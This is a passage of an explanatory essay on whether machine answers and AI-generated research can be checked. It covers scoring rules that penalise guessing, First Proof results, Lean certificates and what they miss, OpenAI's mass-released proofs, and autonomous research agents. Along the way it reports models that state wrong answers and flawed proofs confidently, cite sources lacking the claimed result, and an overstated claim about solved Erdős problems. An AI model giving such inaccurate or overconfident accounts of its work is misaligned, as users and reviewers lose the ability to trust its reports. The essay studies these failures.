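A company might prefer a machine that answers yes or no in every case it covers. Jülich's "design lemma" shows that if such a machine also had a valid certificate for every answer, it would be a general method for deciding the question with evidence. Anyone could settle any of these cases by running the machine and extracting the certificate. If no such method exists within the declared limits, no machine can both answer yes or no in every case and always have a valid certificate.

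The lemma assumes that:

- the machine finishes within its limits and leaves a finite record;
- a definite procedure can find the certificates in that record and check them within the same limits;
- a certificate for "yes" really establishes the claim, and a certificate for "no" really refutes it.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No machine can therefore give a certified yes or no in every such case.

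Jülich points out that the lemma doesn't strictly apply to the corruption case. A committee's finding can satisfy a public standard without proving what happened, and a later finding may overturn it. But companies face much the same choice in practice. A company that wants fewer Undetermined answers can find more evidence, or it can issue claims without certificates, treat missing evidence as a denial, or stop accepting difficult questions. If it refused every question that depended on a congressional finding, its rate of Undetermined answers would fall without the machine settling anything new. Jülich therefore wants companies to count excluded questions separately.

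### Answering only when confident

A simpler rule would let a machine answer whenever it is confident enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring system for tests of language models that would encourage this. The test states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

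p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With t at 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. A model that is 80% confident would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline to answer. At 95% confidence it would average half a point, so it should answer.

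In the corruption case, the two rules could easily conflict. Suppose the chatbot reads the early reports and is 92% confident that the secretary is guilty. With a threshold of 90%, it would accuse him, although nobody had yet shown that he received any money. Its confidence might be justified if 92 of every 100 officials in his position turned out to be guilty. But neither he nor the eight innocent officials would have a specific finding to contest. That is a strong reason to require certificates for accusations against named people.

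A well-founded probability is more useful than "Undetermined" to a doctor who has to choose between two drugs tonight. A threshold t can also reflect the stakes. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, t should be 0.95. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to work out the real harm for every question and user, so they would state a threshold in the instructions.

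The threshold determines whether a model answers, but not how it expresses the answer. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states all 50 answers as plain facts, a user cannot know that 15 are wrong. So a model that passes the threshold should still report how confident it is, at least when the answer matters.

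### Why models guess, and how often they abstain

Kalai and colleagues proposed these penalties because they think ordinary tests lead models to guess. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right, and scores 70. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the threshold would be 75%, and the guesser would score −20. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

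Some errors begin earlier, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but not if developers are trying to raise its scores on tests that reward guessing. A search engine helps only when it finds the answer. When it doesn't, the model still has an incentive to guess. The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

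OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models often don't. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five openly available models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and one that left out something essential. For example, one question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

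The models answered 98.3% of the clear questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When a question was missing its essential detail, they asked for it or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer to the clear questions, the models would have lost about 56 points per 100 answers and done better by never answering. Nobody had told them about such a penalty, so this shows only how badly their normal behaviour would do where mistakes matter.

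Their wording gave users little warning of errors. About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong, which again suggests that they contained some information about their own reliability. But a user who ignored every hedged answer would have reduced the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

Sadi and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and about a quarter of the questions came from a test designed to elicit common misconceptions. The best systems might do considerably better with time to reason and search. But a model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily abstain more often on the rest. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a knowledge test by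 the company Artificial Analysis, a record at the time. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining nearly nine times out of ten, which would mean roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 abstentions for every 100 questions.

### Cost, coverage and careless readers

Certificates take time and money to produce, and Jülich accepts that they may be impractical for systems that must respond at once. Undetermined answers can also cause problems. In his example, a benefits office must decide a claim by a legal deadline, whatever the machine's answer, so it needs a separate rule for cases where the evidence is incomplete. Without one, people with patchy records may face more delays than others, and Jülich wants institutions to monitor this.

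A more serious difficulty is that few empirical claims come with a suitable test. Suppose a health agency lets a machine assert that compound X slows disease Y if patients taking it decline at least 10% more slowly. If a trial puts the effect between 6% and 18%, the answer is Undetermined, and if a larger trial puts it between 11% and 15%, the machine may assert the claim. But such ranges are usually statistical, and a small proportion miss the true value. Jülich allows statistical evidence only where the declared standard specifies what a machine may infer from it.

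A certificate is harder to imagine for the claim that X works by blocking a particular protein, which might depend on dozens of experiments of different kinds. Jülich mentions a system by Ren (2026) that formally proves its conclusions from data its tools have recorded, and abstains if it can't. Such a proof could ensure that the conclusion follows from the data, but not that the data are sound. Even in the corruption case, the most important certificate is a committee's finding, and a corrupt committee could produce a false finding that met every requirement.

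The rule would leave machines with little to say if it applied to every statement about health or politics. It is more reasonable if a machine that can't give a verdict may still describe the evidence. Jülich permits this as long as the description has certificates too. For example, the machine could report that one trial found an effect between 6% and 18%, and leave the patient's doctor to decide what to do. A company might try to avoid the rule by having its chatbot hint at a conclusion instead of stating it. Jülich would treat a hedged verdict such as "it is likely that he is corrupt" as a verdict, but he has no general method for identifying every claim in a free conversation.

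Finally, people may not look at the certificates. Jülich cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues (2026) on political searches, in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to verify an answer. This is a good objection to relying on each reader to protect themselves, but a certificate can be useful even if hardly anyone opens it. Suppose 10,000 people see the same claim, one in 1,000 checks it, and each of those ten has an even chance of noticing a mistake. If they work independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will notice it. That person then needs somewhere to report it, and the correction has to reach everyone else. This protection is much weaker when a chatbot writes a new answer for each patient, because there may be only one person who could check it.

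## Can people still check what machines find?

Mathematics is a good test case because people can check its results more strictly than those of any other subject. A mathematician needs knowledge and time to check a proof, but no laboratory, patients or new data. If machines produce proofs faster than people can check them, other sciences will probably have a worse version of the same problem.

### Proofs that nobody can read through

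The worry is older than modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to confirm that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. Nobody could realistically repeat the computer's part by hand.

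In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, they had expected to be able to read a proof through and check it. He imagined Martians who trust a brilliant mathematician called Simon. After proving many theorems in the ordinary way, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better reasons to trust the computer than the Martians have to trust Simon, but those reasons come from engineering and experience, so a theorem that depends on them is partly empirical.

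Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. Even if he is right, someone who can't survey an argument needs another reason to believe it. Georges Gonthier provided one for the four-colour theorem in 2005, when he used a proof assistant to check the whole argument, including the part done by computer. Readers could then trust one general-purpose checker instead of a program written for a single problem.

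### Ten unpublished lemmas

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions, so a model could not look them up. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published the first ten problems in *First Proof* (February 2026). Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger one, with proofs of about five pages or less. Experts have to grade the answers because a problem may have several correct proofs.

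The organisers first tried publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and published ten attempts. After hearing from experts, its chief scientist said at least six were probably correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered this to at least five, because the company now believed its proof for the second problem was wrong. The comparison with the public models isn't fair, since OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts.

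For the second round, in June, the organisers accepted only systems built on public models and ran them without human help. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that 30 specialists graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix. Seventeen of the 39 passed, five of them as essentially flawless.

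First Proof (2026) ran a third round in October, with ten new problems and a penalty for wrong answers.

| Round | System | Solutions submitted | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Public models, tested by the organisers | 10 | 2 |
| February | OpenAI's unreleased model, run by OpenAI | 10 | At least 5, in OpenAI's view |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several models | 9 | 6 |
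| June | UCLA's Moonshot system | 10 | 5 |
| June | Princeton's Momus | 10 | 1 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| October | Anthropic's Siege | 5 | 3 |

Two other systems took part in October. MerLean, from an academic team, solved four problems, and Humanize, which uses a model anyone can download, solved none. Each round has only ten problems, and they differ from round to round, so the figures are a rough guide to progress. Still, a reader who accepted every solution from a leading public system would have been wrong about half the time in June and less often in October.

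*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five problems. Siege submitted two wrong proofs, compared with GPT-6 Astra's three, but also four fewer correct ones. Abstaining slightly reduced the number of false claims but did not make the remaining claims more reliable.

The mistakes in the June solutions were often hard to see. The systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. On one problem, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, but the paper didn't contain that theorem. On another, it cited a result as true at every point when it holds only at almost every point, and Abouzaid and colleagues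 note that a non-expert would struggle to find this error. At least four of the failed solutions, however, were openly marked as incomplete.

### Nine mathematicians and one proof

The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart cannot grow much faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI released a proof that he was wrong. For some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

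Nine mathematicians then wrote a companion paper. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, did more than confirm the machine's proof. They worked out a shorter and slightly more general version, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Use number theory to build a lattice, a regular grid of points, in a space with many complex coordinates. Choose it so that many of its vectors have length 1 in every coordinate.
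2. Take all the lattice points in a large window. Adding one of these special vectors to a point well inside the window gives another point in the window.
3. Keep one coordinate of each point. The points now lie in a plane, and each pair from the second step is exactly one unit apart.

If there are enough special vectors, the number of pairs exceeds Erdős's limit. The machine had used many prime numbers to obtain the vectors, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, realised that a single prime was enough. Alon and colleagues also traced the main ideas to earlier work in number theory.

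Their version gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an exponent that small, n^ε does not reach 2 until n has more than 10³⁶ digits, so people could check the claim only by checking the proof, not by trying examples.

Two teams have also translated the argument into Lean. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long and assumes two earlier theorems, whose statements the team compared with the published sources by hand. A separate version, by the system Aleph Prover, has roughly 33,000 lines and assumes the same two theorems. So specialists understand the argument, and software has checked its steps, apart from two results that number theorists have used for decades. This checking is very thorough, but it took nine specialists to digest a single proof.

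### What a Lean certificate guarantees

In August OpenAI released ten results at once, on subjects from sphere packing to quantum games. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of Astra found the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

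Such a certificate is a formal proof. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that does the final checking, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The same check applies whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote it. Anyone with a computer can rerun the check, which largely answers Tymoczko's worry about Simon.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel doesn't cover:

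- **Extra axioms.** A file may assume the difficult part as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and normally there should be only three standard ones.
- **Shortcuts.** The command "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without a proof. Other commands leave part of the check to the compiler, so readers have to trust much more code.
- **The wrong statement.** Lean checks the statement in the file, which may not be the one that mathematicians care about.

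Software can find the first two problems, but a person has to look for the third. The unit-distance result shows how small the difference between the intended statement and the formal one can be. The intended statement is that there is one δ greater than zero such that, for infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. If the formal version instead said that, for infinitely many n, there is a δ greater than zero for which such a set exists, δ could be different for each n, and the statement would be easy to prove.

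For example, a million points in a triangular grid have nearly three million unit distances, because each point away from the edge has six neighbours and each pair involves two points. That is more than n^1.07. For a billion points the exponent is only about 1.05, and it keeps falling towards 1 as the grid grows. Erdős knew this, and it doesn't contradict his conjecture. Lean would still accept a proof of the second version, and someone could label the file a disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

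To rule this out, someone has to read the formal statement and all the definitions it uses. The reader should be an outside specialist rather than the system that wrote the proof, because a model that has misunderstood the problem could make the same mistake in the paper and in the Lean file.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes. A Lean check of those solutions would have found nothing wrong.

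### A certificate for a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) claims that such a flow can break down, and comes with a paper and a Lean proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and that another model spent 17 hours on the Lean version.

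Two weeks later, mathematicians believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, as NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports. (The announcement also started a dispute over credit.)

In a study published on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code proves the result, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

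So the theorem may be secure even if the paper contains a mistake. But a mathematician who spends months on the 166 pages can't assume that Lean has checked the steps she is reading. The Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved and says the proof still needs to be verified, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Clay problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles. Outsiders can't check the claim, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee reasonably wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

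### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October. After giving an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An outside advisory group of mathematicians helped plan the release but said its involvement did not validate the results.

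OpenAI made its first corrections a day later. It withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two others that depended on it. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits its own internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

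Infobae's 29 November article still lists three withdrawals. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence of quality, because it could mean either that there are few errors or that few people have finished reading.

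The way the manuscripts are written makes them slower to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before.

People also can't confirm how much the machine did alone. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single prompt to a single agent had produced nearly every paper, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. A proof can be correct even if the company is wrong about how it was produced, but anyone who wants to give such a model more autonomy needs to know whether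 people helped it.

### How many reviewers it would take

First Proof's second round gives a rough estimate of how much time expert review takes. Thirty referees met for two days and graded 39 solutions, or about 1.5 expert-days per solution (60 in total). That is probably too low for OpenAI's manuscripts, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages, already had a human proof of each problem, and could ask the same referees to read several solutions to one problem. The table below includes two higher guesses.

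| Expert-days per manuscript | Total for 722 manuscripts | Working days for 30 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,083 | 36 |
| 10 | 7,220 | 241 |
| 30 | 21,660 | 722 |

If each check takes ten days, 30 people would need more than a working year to check everything. But more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement criticising how OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If each of them spent one day checking, they could cover the whole release.

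But most of them couldn't referee most of the papers. Suppose that 40 of the manuscripts are in a field that only 12 people can follow, and that each of them can spare ten days a year. If each manuscript takes ten days to review, all 40 would take 400 days. The 12 reviewers have 120 days a year between them, so they would need a little over three years. The average result took the model about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI could release another batch long before the reviewers finished.

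Not every manuscript is worth spending ten days on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Specialists can ignore results they don't need, as long as nobody else relies on them.

Lean reduces the work much more. Suppose that each of the 372 groups has one main result, that a full review takes ten days, and that comparing a Lean statement with the intended one takes half a day. Without Lean, reviewing the main results would take 3,720 days. With Lean proofs for 42% of them, it takes about 2,240 days, and if all of them had Lean proofs, it would take 186.

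This is a strong argument for formalising results before releasing them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. OpenAI could reply that mathematicians benefit from seeing promising ideas early, and that some subjects may be hard to formalise because Lean's library lacks the background. In that case it could release the unchecked proofs as conjectures with suggested arguments, which would require much less of readers.

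Reviewers could also check a random sample of the unformalised results. If they examined 50 and found five wrong, the overall error rate would probably lie between 3% and 22%. Mathematicians would then know how cautious to be about the rest, though not which ones to distrust.

Asking another language model is easier but proves little. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. This reply doesn't show whether the proof or the chatbot is wrong. A model is more useful if it points to a step that a person or Lean can then check.

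### Does human review improve results?

Reviewers don't always make results more reliable, although the calculations so far have assumed they do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

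The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something went better. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no clear difference. These experiments are too old to show what AI can do now, but if the pattern holds, adding a person will harm results more often as AI improves.

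Reviewers may also accept too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of them were given advice with planted errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the other doctors. There was no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to stop the errors from misleading them. The radiologists reading mammograms also followed wrong suggestions.

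Refereeing a proof differs from most of these tasks because a referee can sometimes show that the machine is wrong, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a machine often has only another opinion. In First Proof's second round, referees found an explicit counterexample to a lemma that one of the systems had used, which proved the lemma false regardless of whether the referees or the system had the better record.

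This suggests requiring reviewers who reject a machine's result to give an objection that other people can check, such as a counterexample, a missing step or a source that doesn't support the claim. In the earlier example of a scientist and a more accurate machine, the scientist improved the results only if she corrected the machine's errors at almost five times the rate at which she changed its right answers to wrong ones. This requirement should prevent many of the bad corrections, but it would help less with errors she never notices.

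Nobody has measured how many errors proof referees miss. First Proof can't measure this because it treats the referees' verdicts as correct. There was at least one warning in the first round, when OpenAI, with feedback from experts, counted its solution to the second problem as probably correct and later changed its mind. To measure the miss rate, organisers could plant errors in some of the proofs they give referees, as Qazi and colleagues did with medical advice, or have Lean check proofs that the referees have already accepted.

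### Fields without a proof checker

Other sciences have no tool like Lean that can check a whole result, but software can check parts of one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests a program that compares the numbers in a paper written by an AI agent with the files from the runs that supposedly produced them. The program distinguishes fabricated numbers, which appear nowhere in the files, from misattributed ones, which are real but come from a different run. A reader could easily miss a misattributed number because it looks plausible and does appear in the files.

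Suppose a machine reports that compound X slowed the growth of diseased cells by 30%. The program could detect that the 30% came from a different dose, but not that the cells were contaminated or that "slowed the growth of cells" had become "slows the disease" in the abstract. As with Lean, someone still has to compare what the software checked with what the paper claims, and in biology the two usually differ more.

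The referees' experience in mathematics also suggests where to look. A polished methods section is poor evidence that the inference is sound. If machines write up the easy parts carefully and rush the hard one, a biologist with an afternoon to spare should start with the step the conclusion most depends on, even if the authors call it routine, and open the sources cited for it.

A biologist who doubts a machine's result on compound X usually can't settle the matter at her desk. A mathematician can refute a lemma with one counterexample, but the biologist may have to repeat the experiment. If a machine released 700 such claims and each replication took one person four weeks, the replications would take about 58 years of work. Robots could do some of it, provided they don't repeat the original machine's mistakes.

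For most experimental claims, people can check a few results thoroughly or many superficially. A laboratory that can run 20 replications a year gains little from a machine that produces 700 findings, unless it can identify the 20 most worth repeating without relying on the machine's confidence estimates.

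## Does more autonomy yield more knowledge?

If people are the slowest step in research, as advocates of unlimited autonomy argue, removing them should speed up discovery. Several teams have tested systems that do much of a research project alone, mostly in machine learning and biology. These systems can produce code, text and hypotheses far faster than people can. It is harder to say how much of this output is knowledge, partly because people did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests.

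### Papers that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, does machine learning research, where experiments usually need only a computer. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave it the theme of a conference workshop, the limitations of deep learning. The program worked on its own from generating ideas to writing papers, and discarded ideas that were too close to published work. People edited nothing, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage and ended up with three papers to submit.

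AI had written three of the 43 papers under review at the workshop. The reviewers knew that some were written by AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand, because scientists have not yet settled how to disclose research written entirely by AI.

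The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was accepted and a 22% chance that at most one was. So The AI Scientist can write a paper of workshop standard, but nobody has shown that it does so as often as a typical participant. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers and thought none was good enough for the main conference.

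They argue that the human selection only saved money, since the program would have produced the same three papers along with others. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the three among the others. A program that submitted everything would probably have had a lower success rate.

According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, the successful paper tested whether a neural network would generalise better if training discouraged its internal representations from changing abruptly from one step to the next. The paper reported that this doesn't reliably work, and that negative result is a small addition to knowledge.

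Lu and colleagues would like a program to do the selecting too. Their Automated Reviewer, which combines five reviews by a language model, is about as accurate as human reviewers on one measure, balanced accuracy. This is the average of two rates: the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers that it rejects. Both score 66%, but they make opposite mistakes:

| | Accepts a paper the conference rejected | Rejects a paper the conference accepted |
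|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, on papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

The two rows come from different conferences, so the comparison is rough, but the difference matters for a machine that writes papers cheaply. Suppose it writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 deserve acceptance. At these rates, human reviewers would accept about 186, 24 of them good. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 536, 42 of them good. It would find more of the good papers, but a reader would also have to get through nearly 500 bad ones.

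Autoscience's system Carl is harder to assess. The company announced in 2025 that workshop reviewers at the same conference had accepted papers by Carl. It says people approved some of the research steps and handled citations and formatting. *The more you automate, the less you see*, which compares several such systems, lists Carl's code as unreleased and does not give the system full credit for automating hypotheses, experiments or writing.

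Acceptances are also weak evidence unless readers know how many submissions failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the successes.

### When the original authors are the judges

Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter test. They took research questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an AI agent, and asked researchers behind the original papers to review what the agent wrote. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

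Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had five days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for computing. During the runs, people fixed a software fault, extended the time limit to six days, and asked for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. Nine of the 11 coauthors who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

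The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had objected similarly that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the conclusion. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

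Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the two agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better, and both dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

The team repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software. The model used better data. However, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

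These findings may not generalise far. The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the main researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged weak negative results.

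Even so, the study counts against the view that people mainly slow machines down. The agents didn't have to wait for approval and ran their experiments on computers, yet they stopped exploring far too early. A person who checked in after five hours might have sent the persona agent back to its other ideas, but the study didn't test this.

Agents have done better on tasks where a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents reportedly beat human results, including one in AI safety research on using weaker models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

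### Drugs that machines chose and people tested

In biology, people also had to do the experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also called Robin, that looks for new uses for existing drugs. The researchers gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. It chose to look for drugs that help certain retinal cells swallow and clear away debris, then used about 400 more papers to propose and rank 30 candidates.

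Human researchers tested the top five drugs. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they already had them. They then uploaded the data and told Robin what kind of analysis to do. One drug, Y-27632, had helped the cells. Robin recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

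Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold. When people analysed the experiment, they found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses show an increase, but Robin's estimate is more than four times as large. Such analyses depend on which cells the analyst excludes, for example as dead or as clumps, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these choices vary between scientists and between runs of the program. Robin can analyse the same data ten times and look for a consensus, but all ten runs may make the same mistake.

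The idea was also closer to existing work than it might appear. Robin had read a paper showing that Y-27632 helps some of these cells clear debris, and other researchers had suggested this class of drugs for the other main form of macular degeneration. Robin's contribution was to connect the two, which is useful if nobody else had done it. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, note that the version since published in *Nature* includes further validation in material taken directly from people. None of this evidence shows that the drug helps patients.

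Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, has AI agents debate them and ranks them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

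### The same system with and without guidance

Gottweis and colleagues then told Co-Scientist to propose drugs without expert help or data on which genes cancer cells depend on. Experts still chose the top three for testing, and one of them, KIRA6, worked.

Three of five drugs worked with guidance and one of three without. The success rate was nearly twice as high with guidance, but the numbers are much too small to show that guidance caused the difference. If guidance had no effect, at least three of the four successful drugs would still be in the guided group half the time by chance.

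The second task was also harder because it excluded drugs with earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Binimetinib, one of the guided successes, had already been tested in a clinical trial in some leukaemia patients, with limited benefit. Results also varied widely among the drugs and cell lines counted as successes. KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison, but two other leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the comparison cells did.

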